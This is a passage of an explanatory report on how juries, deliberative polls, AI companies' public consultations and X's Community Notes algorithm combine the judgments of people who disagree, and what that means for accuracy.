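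White jurors also cited more facts and made fewer errors in mixed groups, so the Black jurors' contributions didn't account for the whole difference. White jurors in these groups were less inclined to convict even before the discussion began. Perhaps they thought more carefully because they expected to explain themselves to people who might disagree. If so, a diverse panel has an advantage that annotators working alone lack, beyond the way independent errors cancel out in Condorcet's theorem. The experiment used only one case and a small number of juries, though, and it measured accuracy about what had been presented in court. Nobody could check whether the juries were right about the defendant's guilt.

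### What happens when everyone must agree

Under majority rule, jurors can stop listening to the minority once they have enough votes. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested the effect of the decision rule in *Inside the Jury* (1983), using 69 mock juries that watched the same re-enacted murder trial. Some juries needed all twelve votes to reach a verdict, some needed ten and others needed eight. Juries that needed all twelve took longer and discussed the evidence more thoroughly, and jurors in small minorities took a larger part in their discussions.

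In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries more likely to convict innocent people, even though it lets one doubtful juror prevent a conviction. Under this rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this might conclude that their own doubts are probably mistaken if eleven other people have seen signs of guilt.

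Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of twelve jurors privately gets one clue, which points the right way 80% of the time. They can't discuss their clues, and each wants to convict only if the chance of guilt is above 90%. A clue that points to guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and a clue that points to innocence divides them by 4. If one juror's clue points to innocence, and the other eleven vote as their clues point and all vote to convict, there are eleven clues for guilt and one for innocence. The odds of guilt are then 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the juror whose clue points to innocence should also vote to convict.

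But if every juror voted to convict regardless of their clue, the votes would carry no information. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's solution, jurors whose clue points to guilt always vote to convict. The others vote to convict about 58% of the time in this example, which makes the chance of guilt, given eleven other guilty votes, exactly 90%. The table compares the results with honest voting.

| Rule and voting | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
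|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | Almost none | 93% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven of twelve, honest votes | 0.4% | 2% |

When jurors vote strategically, juries that must be unanimous convict more innocent people than juries that need only seven votes, and they also acquit far more guilty people. Under the seven-vote rule, jurors with these preferences have no reason to vote against their clues. That rule does so well because the clues are independent, which evidence in a real trial rarely is.

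Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the argument in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). People in groups of three or six each drew a coloured ball, then voted on which of two jars the balls came from. Under unanimity, many voted against what their own ball suggested, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups still made fewer errors equivalent to convicting an innocent person under unanimity than under majority rule. Small departures from the predicted behaviour greatly affect the outcome when a single vote can block a conviction.

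The theory also leaves out discussion, which real juries rely on. If jurors share their clues honestly, they can pool the evidence and vote the same way, so the decision rule matters much less. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) that groups that could talk freely made similar decisions under different voting rules. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model also assumes that a divided jury acquits, whereas a real one is hung and the prosecutor can retry the case. Peter Coughlan (2000) showed that allowing for mistrials gives jurors more reason to vote honestly.

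Annotators are closer to the situation in the model, because they usually vote without talking. If a developer blocked an answer only when every annotator flagged it, and the annotators knew this, some might flag answers they thought were fine. The developer could avoid this problem by not telling annotators how their votes will be combined, or by letting them discuss the answer first.

When a question polarises the pool, requiring unanimity would prevent almost every verdict, right or wrong. If a developer drew panels of twelve at random from the evenly split pool described earlier, in which 47.5% of people give the right answer, fewer than one panel in a thousand would be unanimous before discussion.

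## Deliberative polls and public input to AI

Jurors share a body of evidence because a judge controls what reaches them. In a deliberative poll, ordinary citizens instead share a briefing that people on rival sides have approved. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. AI companies have also started consulting the public about how chatbots should behave, though mostly by quicker methods.

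### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its members on the issues before showing them any material. Participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. They meet, usually over a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. A trained moderator makes sure each group considers the arguments on both sides, and must not hint at a personal view. The groups agree on questions to put to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.

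At the end, participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in confidence. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without getting the briefing or taking part in the discussions. If the control group's opinions change too, the organisers can subtract that change from the participants' change to estimate the effect of the weekend.

Unlike a jury, the groups don't have to reach a verdict. The result is the second set of answers, which may show as much disagreement as the first. An outnumbered participant therefore has less reason to give in than a juror in a small minority.

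### Who approves the facts

The best-known recent example is America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019. Policy experts from both parties prepared a 55-page handbook, according to Claremont McKenna College's *James Fishkin and Larry Diamond at NY Times*. An advisory committee helped vet it, according to the organisers' summary, *America in One Room*. The handbook was meant to give the strongest evidence-based arguments on each side (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*).

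The handbook thus gave participants shared background evidence without requiring them to agree on any answer. During the weekend, they also had a partly shared procedure for settling factual questions. A small group could send a question to neutral fact-checkers, who replied while the discussions were still going on. It could also ask the expert panel, whose members might give conflicting answers.

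Fishkin and colleagues don't describe a rule for facts on which the committee vetting the briefing disagrees. The organisers could leave such a fact out, or print each side's version as an argument. In a poll about spacing out toddlers' vaccines, the committee might include people who accept the CDC's 2025 page on autism and people who reject it. Leaving autism out would then deprive parents of evidence they need, and printing both versions would make a settled question look open. The method requires substantial agreement between the two sides before the weekend starts, but only among a few representatives.

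### What changed in Dallas

The survey organisation NORC at the University of Chicago recruited 526 registered voters for the event, 523 of whom completed it, and a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) and spent the weekend alternating between groups of about 13 people and question sessions with experts.

Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that sharply split the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most of the other members of each party who took a position leaned toward their own party's end. Compared with the control group, the parties ended up significantly closer together, or on the same side, on 20 of the 26.

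The table shows the average distance between the two parties' mean ratings, worked out from the published figures for each proposal.

| Subject | Proposals | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

About three quarters of the gap between the parties remained on Sunday afternoon. It shrank least on the environment, where most proposals concerned climate change.

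Support for some proposals shifted greatly. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. The parties didn't always both move toward the middle. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the midpoint, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved much more. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show which party was closer to the truth, or whether either was close.

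People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened by chance, since they could only move inwards, but they moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans also warmed by 13 points and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14, both from about 20, while the control group's feelings hardly changed.

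The organisers also tested participants' knowledge with seven questions on topics such as the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax rate on capital gains. The average score rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point. This is the most direct evidence that the weekend improved factual beliefs, but it is limited because the answers were mostly things anyone could look up, and participants still got 40% wrong. The average also doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans came closer on facts they had disputed. Fishkin and colleagues speculate that deliberation makes people less receptive to partisan falsehoods, but the Dallas results they report don't test this.

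Another poll shows why changes of opinion can't be used to measure accuracy. In 2007, participants in Sofia, Bulgaria, discussed policy towards the Roma minority. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that support for keeping the Roma in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%. That statement is at least partly a factual claim, but the poll had no reference answer to show whether participants had learned something or picked up a prejudice.

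### What was left a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Ten months after the weekend, participants' scores had moved a long way back towards their starting points, and the remaining change could no longer be distinguished from the control group's.

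Participants' voting intentions, however, differed from the control group's. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. Ten months after the event, participants were also more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress, a topic the weekend hadn't covered.

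The 28-point lead could mean that the event favoured one side. Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants moved to the right on the economy, although they moved to the left on the other four subjects. The researchers also found no sign that the two groups differed because certain kinds of people had dropped out. Neither finding rules out a slant in the briefing or the panels. A stronger test would be to give different groups briefings written by different committees.

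Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinions don't undermine a consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who trains a model on judgments collected on the last day, but less well to one who briefs a panel of annotators once and then employs them for a year.

### When like-minded people talk

An experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They met in groups, usually of six, with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group discussed each subject for about 15 minutes and tried to agree on a position, and members gave their opinions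 privately before and after. Liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and conservatives more conservative, so their views ended up further apart.

Cass Sunstein gives two reasons why like-minded groups tend to become more extreme after discussion. Most of the arguments members hear favor the side they already lean toward. Members also compare themselves with the rest of the group and shift their positions to keep up with it.

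The Dallas event differed from the Colorado experiment in at least five ways. Its groups were politically mixed, they had a balanced briefing, moderators brought up neglected arguments, the discussions lasted a weekend, and nobody asked for a group position. Any of these could explain some of the contrast, but comparing the two studies can't show which mattered most because they all changed at once.

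Other research suggests that grouping like-minded people together isn't enough by itself to polarise them. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) grouped Finns with similar views on immigration, but gave them background information, a facilitator and rules for discussion, and found little of the polarisation seen in Colorado. In the experiment on partisan crowds described earlier, members of the same party became more accurate about numerical facts after seeing one another's answers. They exchanged only estimates, which may have left less room for one-sided argument.

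If a developer wants annotators to confer, groups with mixed outlooks are probably the safest choice. A balanced briefing and a moderator may have much of the same benefit, which would be useful where most of the available annotators share one outlook. But none of these experiments tested annotators, and the Colorado study measured opinions about policy, so it doesn't show that its participants became less accurate.

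### Objections to the method

Critics have asked why organisers should pay for a meeting when they could send people the briefing. Fishkin and colleagues answer that in earlier polls which separated the two, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. They add that information alone can "backfire" and entrench partisans' views. This second point now looks weaker, because Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. A briefing may therefore be enough to correct some factual beliefs, even if changing opinions about policy takes discussion.

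Another worry is that moderators or fellow participants push people towards the approved view. Fishkin and colleagues reply that participants answer in confidence and never vote by show of hands. More than 90% of them strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This is evidence against obvious pressure, but participants might not notice a moderator who gave one side's arguments slightly more time.

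People who agree to spend a long weekend discussing politics may also be unusual. Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group before the event and found almost no difference in how reasonable the two groups thought their political opponents were. The groups differed significantly on two of seven questions about general political knowledge.

The most practical objection is that a few hundred people can't change the views of a whole country. Fishkin and colleagues propose online video discussions with an automated moderator, which would avoid travel and hotel costs. If the aim is to spread deliberation rather than measure public opinion, they think organisers could assign volunteers to mixed groups instead of drawing a random sample.

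### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies face the same choice between a slow consultation with a common briefing and a quick one without it. Meta has tried the slow kind in its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in an online deliberative poll about the principles that should guide AI chatbots. Majorities agreed, for example, that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations and could behave like a human, provided that users knew about it. The poll gave Meta a set of survey percentages to interpret. Meta has not published a comparison of how a model behaved before and after the poll.

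Anthropic trained a model on what the public had asked for. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass on short statements but can't reply to them. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

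Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. In this case it found two, one about twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which for two groups is

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives the smaller group something close to a veto. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 87% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. Huang and colleagues kept only statements that scored at least 0.723, so they would have excluded this one. They chose that cutoff because it yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles Anthropic used in training.

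*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is true in that dissenting participants still have to live with the result, but a bare majority was far from enough. Most of the statements were also uncontroversial, with a typical gap of about 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed.

The researchers rewrote the winning statements as instructions to choose one response over another. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of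 a test of social bias, and it more often declined to give political opinions. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so they couldn't say how far training had made the model follow the public's wishes.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, asking them to judge examples rather than write rules. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences could have influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec, so some of this agreement may have come from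 that training.

Where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI looked for changes to it that would reduce the disagreement. An AI system proposed some changes and tested whether they increased agreement. A researcher who had read the participants' explanations proposed others and noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. After an internal review, which also considered risks such as mass political manipulation, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final wording with the participants.

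OpenAI's participants supplied evidence about what people want, in Coyne's terms, while the company kept the authority to decide. The exercise changed a document, but OpenAI didn't report how much it changed the models' behaviour. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback that OpenAI is still investing in.

### Facts behind the rules

All three companies asked mainly how AI should behave. None asked, for example, whether vaccines cause autism, and OpenAI deliberately chose prompts for which the best answer might be subjective. Meta's forum gave participants a common briefing, while those in the other two exercises relied on what they already believed.

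Some of the rules still concerned how a chatbot should handle facts. One principle in the public's constitution favours the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence in the validity of that information". When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained at length why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer. The researchers wrote this prompt and several others to bring out differences, so it doesn't show how the models behave in general, but it shows how a rule about objectivity can lead to a firm answer on a disputed fact.

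The participants in Anthropic's exercise voted for objectivity, but they didn't vote on whether the moon landing happened. The model's training data supplied the facts, and a language model judged which responses were more objective. Two people who expect opposite answers about vaccines can therefore both vote for "unbiased and objective" answers and be counted as agreeing. The exercise's low polarisation shows that Americans share many ideas about how a chatbot should behave, but not that they would recognise the same answer as objective.

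This division of labour may be sensible. The public chooses a general policy towards evidence, which it has some right to decide, and doesn't have to settle thousands of factual questions. But it works only while people accept the answers the policy produces. OpenAI found that people departed from its Model Spec mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In the last category, people may have disliked the tone of a reply or believed the theory it criticised, and a ranking, like an annotator's click, doesn't distinguish between the two.

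### A machine that drafts common ground

Polis can find agreement only on statements that somebody has already written. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that writes new ones, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people could reach agreement through free and rational discussion.

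Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses these to draft a new set. Finally, the members say which of the revised statements they prefer.

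The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' opinions also tended to converge. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with about 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

The successful statements gave weight to dissenting opinions instead of just repeating the majority's, which helps when people disagree about what a government should do. However, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts. Its designers trained it to find wording that people would endorse, so if every member of a group believed that spacing out vaccines was healthier, a good statement of their common ground would repeat the mistake.

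### Whether acceptance is evidence of truth

People's acceptance of a statement is evidence for it only if they are more likely to accept it when it is true than when it is false. Group-aware consensus shows how badly this can fail. Suppose a developer used Anthropic's cutoff of 0.723 to choose factual statements about vaccine schedules, with these levels of agreement:

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Score | Result |
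|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, but disputed by one group | 90% | 5% | 0.045 | Rejected |
| False, but widely believed | 90% | 85% | 0.765 | Accepted |
| True, but vague | 95% | 95% | 0.903 | Accepted |

The vague statement might be that parents should talk to a doctor they trust. Both groups can accept it because it leaves out the point they disagree on. Reward models can score a vague reply higher for a similar reason, as in the earlier example of three answers to a parent.

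When a machine searches for wording that a panel will accept, the panel's acceptance becomes weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a panel accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and half of the claims it sees are true. An accepted claim is then 80% likely to be true. Now suppose a system writes five versions of every claim and keeps the claim if the panel accepts any of them. If the panel's reactions to the five versions were unrelated, it would accept nearly all the true claims and 67% of the false ones, so an accepted claim would be only 60% likely to be true. In practice, people would react similarly to similar wordings, which would make the drop smaller. A system that could predict their reactions and write hundreds of drafts might make it larger again.

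Acceptance by two opposed groups can be much stronger evidence if they don't make the same mistakes. If each group independently accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a claim that both accept is about 94% likely to be true. If they share all their misconceptions, the figure stays at 80% after the second group's approval. A developer could estimate where a real pool falls between these cases by mixing in statements with reliable reference answers and counting how many false ones both groups accept. These statements should include some that each group tends to get wrong.

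## Community Notes: a deployed system for raters who disagree

X, formerly Twitter, already relies on approval from opposed groups to decide which corrections to publish. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses the ratings to determine whether everyone on X sees the note. X launched the programme in January 2021, and by March 2025 about 1.15 million people had submitted 135 million ratings. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or tested similar systems.

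These raters choose what to judge, unlike the paid crowds in the fact-checking experiments. According to *Be verified*, an explanation of the system, volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no record of rule violations. X doesn't ask about their politics or expect them to agree.

### How the algorithm handles disagreement

Until February 2022, X published a note when a large enough share of its raters found it helpful. A camp that supplied most of the raters could therefore publish notes that only its own members liked. The current algorithm tries to work out why each person gave each rating. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models the rating that person u gives to note n as

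predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general average, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. The model predicts a higher rating when both positions are on the same side of zero, because their product is then positive, and a lower rating when they are on opposite sides.

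The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings alone, by searching for the values that best predict those ratings. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the learned axis matched the main political divide in all 13 countries studied. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

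According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears only if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, such as whether its helpful ratings outnumber its unhelpful ones by a large enough margin.

Suppose that raters in camp A all have a position of +1, raters in camp B all have a position of −1, and everyone is equally lenient (i_u = 0). Let μ be 0.17, the value that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, obtained when they ran the algorithm on X's data. One accurate note divides the camps in the same way as the two-group panel described earlier, with approval from 90% of A and 5% of B. The two camps' average ratings give

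0.17 + i_n + f_n = 0.90

0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0.05

Adding the equations gives i_n = 0.305, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.425. The table compares this note with a false one that contradicts it and with one that both camps like.

| Note | Helpful, camp A | Helpful, camp B | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, backed by A | 90% | 5% | 0.305 | 0.425 | No |
| False, backed by B | 10% | 95% | 0.355 | −0.425 | No |
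| Backed by both | 80% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.05 | Yes |

If 90% of the raters came from camp A, the first note would have 81.5% approval and the third 79%, so a simple count would rank the first one higher. A note's i_n doesn't depend on the mix of raters, so changing the mix can't reverse the algorithm's decision the way it could reverse the majority's verdict on this kind of question in the jury example. However, the algorithm withholds both the true note and the false one.

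In the earlier model of a judgment as truth plus group offset plus noise, f_u × f_n captures how the groups' offsets differ. It can't capture an error both groups make, so a false note both groups believe can still get a high helpfulness score.

### Why a good note may have to wait

The example leaves out a penalty that the algorithm applies to large values. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on f_n, so the algorithm tends to attribute support to a shared outlook when it can. Laprevotte shows that the effect on a note's score is like starting with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With k real ratings,

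i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

where r is the helpfulness that the real ratings imply without this penalty. The note backed by both camps has an r of 0.58, so it needs 20 ratings, divided evenly between the camps, before i_n reaches 0.40. This protects against publishing a note because its first few raters happened to like it, but it also delays good notes that attract little attention.

X added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, on 10 November 2025. After the main model has processed a note, the Gaussian scorer can publish it with fewer ratings, using its own threshold of 0.51. Public comments to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, link a new scoring method X announced that month to criticism that notes appeared too slowly. X also uses variants of the main model for newer regions, smaller language communities and certain topics.

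A published note can disappear after people have seen it, because the algorithm keeps updating its status as ratings arrive (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026). X normally locks the status two weeks after the note is written.

### Accuracy, coverage and speed

The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found that 97% were entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, cite this result in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. That rate is impressive on a subject that divides people by party, but it doesn't show how many accurate vaccine notes weren't published.

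Most notes are never published. Of the notes that called a post misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 11.97% became visible to the public, raters agreed that 2.81% were unhelpful, and 85.22% remained undecided. Laprevotte found a similar publication rate in more recent data. Of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, 91,670 (10.7%) were published. Some undecided notes were inaccurate or unnecessary, so not all of them deserved publication.

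A low publication rate can also reduce the supply of notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that people were far more likely to write another note if X had published their first.

Notes often arrive late as well. In early 2025, the median note that X published qualified 4 hours and 47 minutes after it was written and 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours, so most of the people who will see the post may already have seen it before a note appears. A late note can still help, since Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears.

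Professional fact-checkers provide some of the evidence for these notes, but few notes cite them directly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links to fact-checking organisations in 3.5% of proposed notes, compared with at least 25.9% for established news outlets, 17.4% for other X posts and 8.9% for Wikipedia. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite research that found such links in at least 5% of English-language notes and 7% of the published ones. They also cite a report that X published 12% of notes that linked to a fact-check, compared with 8.3% of notes overall. The higher rate may be because fact-checks persuade raters, or because they exist mainly for claims that are easy to disprove. Counting links also misses any help that note writers got indirectly, through news stories based on fact-checkers' work.

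### Did the new algorithm make raters less partisan?

Raters might behave differently once they know that a note needs support from more than one camp. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before X changed the algorithm on 28 February 2022 with the seven months after. Their data covered 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Their alignment score, which is higher when contributors divide more cleanly into two hostile groups, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. It also fell among people who were active in both periods.

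Contributors also became more negative. The share of interactions in which one contributor tended to reject another's notes rose from 32% to 39%, although these rejections followed party lines less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the programme's incentives may be partly responsible. New members earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the final decisions, and spotting a flaw in a bad note is often easier than checking every source in a good one. This rule also rewards people for predicting what other raters will decide, whether or not they agree with the decision.

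The change may have improved the notes, but the evidence is weak. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The study can't establish that the algorithm caused the fall in polarisation either, because the programme was growing and other things on the platform changed during the same months. X did tell contributors about the new rule in a banner, so the rule could plausibly have affected their behaviour.

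### True notes that divide the camps

The system's main weakness is that a true note may never appear if the camps disagree about it. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a clear case from June 2026. An automated news feed updated some candidates' vote totals a minute before it updated those of Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Posts then claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. He had gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. County records showed this, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration publicly called the claim false.

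DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but none of the 60 reached the public. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no consensus. The system also withheld the eight notes that defended the claim, but people still saw the posts without a correction.

X generally publishes a smaller share of election notes than of other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the two shares around four elections, from a month before each election to a week after.

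| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. Election notes may also have been less accurate on average. But Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to get enough agreement.

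A note can pass without a majority in both camps. In the simplified example, if a note has 50 ratings, half from each camp, and everyone in camp A approves of it, the formula requires approval from about 28% of camp B. As with an evenly split jury, a minority that disagrees with its own group can decide the outcome. In Los Angeles, too few people on one side seem to have disagreed with their group.

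Defenders of the system reply that a platform shouldn't decide what is true. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it does not want to be one of "the arbiters of truth" and leaves the decisions to users. Fact-checkers' verdicts don't help much if people reject them as biased, but people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, according to *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of Community Notes data by the research organisation ISD. ISD also concluded that the features that earn this trust make the system less effective on polarising content.

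This is a good argument for requiring broad support before the platform attaches a correction to someone's post, but a weaker one for having no other way to correct false claims. The platform also remains responsible even though users do the rating, because it chooses how much agreement to require. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that this choice determines how much polarising material goes without a note. DiResta supports using Community Notes alongside professional fact-checking, which could deal with claims like the one about Pratt.

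### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong as those of notes X has already published. The rule would compare notes on four measures within each of the two camps: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre of the axis. A new note would have to do at least as well as five published notes on all eight measures. Those five notes can be about any subject, because they serve only as examples of how much support was enough.

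The rule adds three safeguards. It blocks a note if raters rejected an earlier note with ratings at least as strong on every measure. It requires total support equal to about eight typical ratings. It also requires the note to still qualify if one more person from either camp opposes it as strongly as possible.

In a replay of the 857,256 notes written since November 2025, the new rule selected 105,019, including 75.4% of those that X had published. Used alongside the current system, it would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster.

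To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These people are less likely to have sought out a subject they care about. Of their helpful and unhelpful ratings, 85.8% were helpful for the added notes, 86.5% for the notes that only X published, and 90.8% for everything X published, so the additions were rated slightly less helpful than a typical published note. The rule approved some additions before the point at which X would have fixed their status, and about a third of these no longer qualified by then. This test also measured helpfulness, so it doesn't show how many of the added notes were accurate.

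Publishing by precedent mainly helps notes that have good ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed the main model's other checks, and found that about a third would qualify with more ratings like those they already had. The rule would probably not have helped the notes about Los Angeles, which had enough ratings but lacked support from both camps.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments respond strongly to a note's quality, after allowing for each rater's leniency and political outlook. Their method was about as accurate as the existing one with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. It too would speed up decisions more than settle disputes between the camps.

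### When some raters coordinate

Because a note needs support from both sides to appear, each side has some power to block notes, and a small group may be able to use that power deliberately. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's algorithm, as it stood in June 2025, on simulated ratings. They found that if 5% to 20% of raters coordinated to reject helpful notes with a particular slant, they could keep nearly all of those notes from appearing. Fewer coordinated raters were needed when the other raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side. The algorithm still published notes with the opposite slant, so the public would have seen mainly one side's corrections.

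Even when all the simulated raters were honest, the algorithm usually left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test in which every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that many of the errors came from a shortage of ratings.

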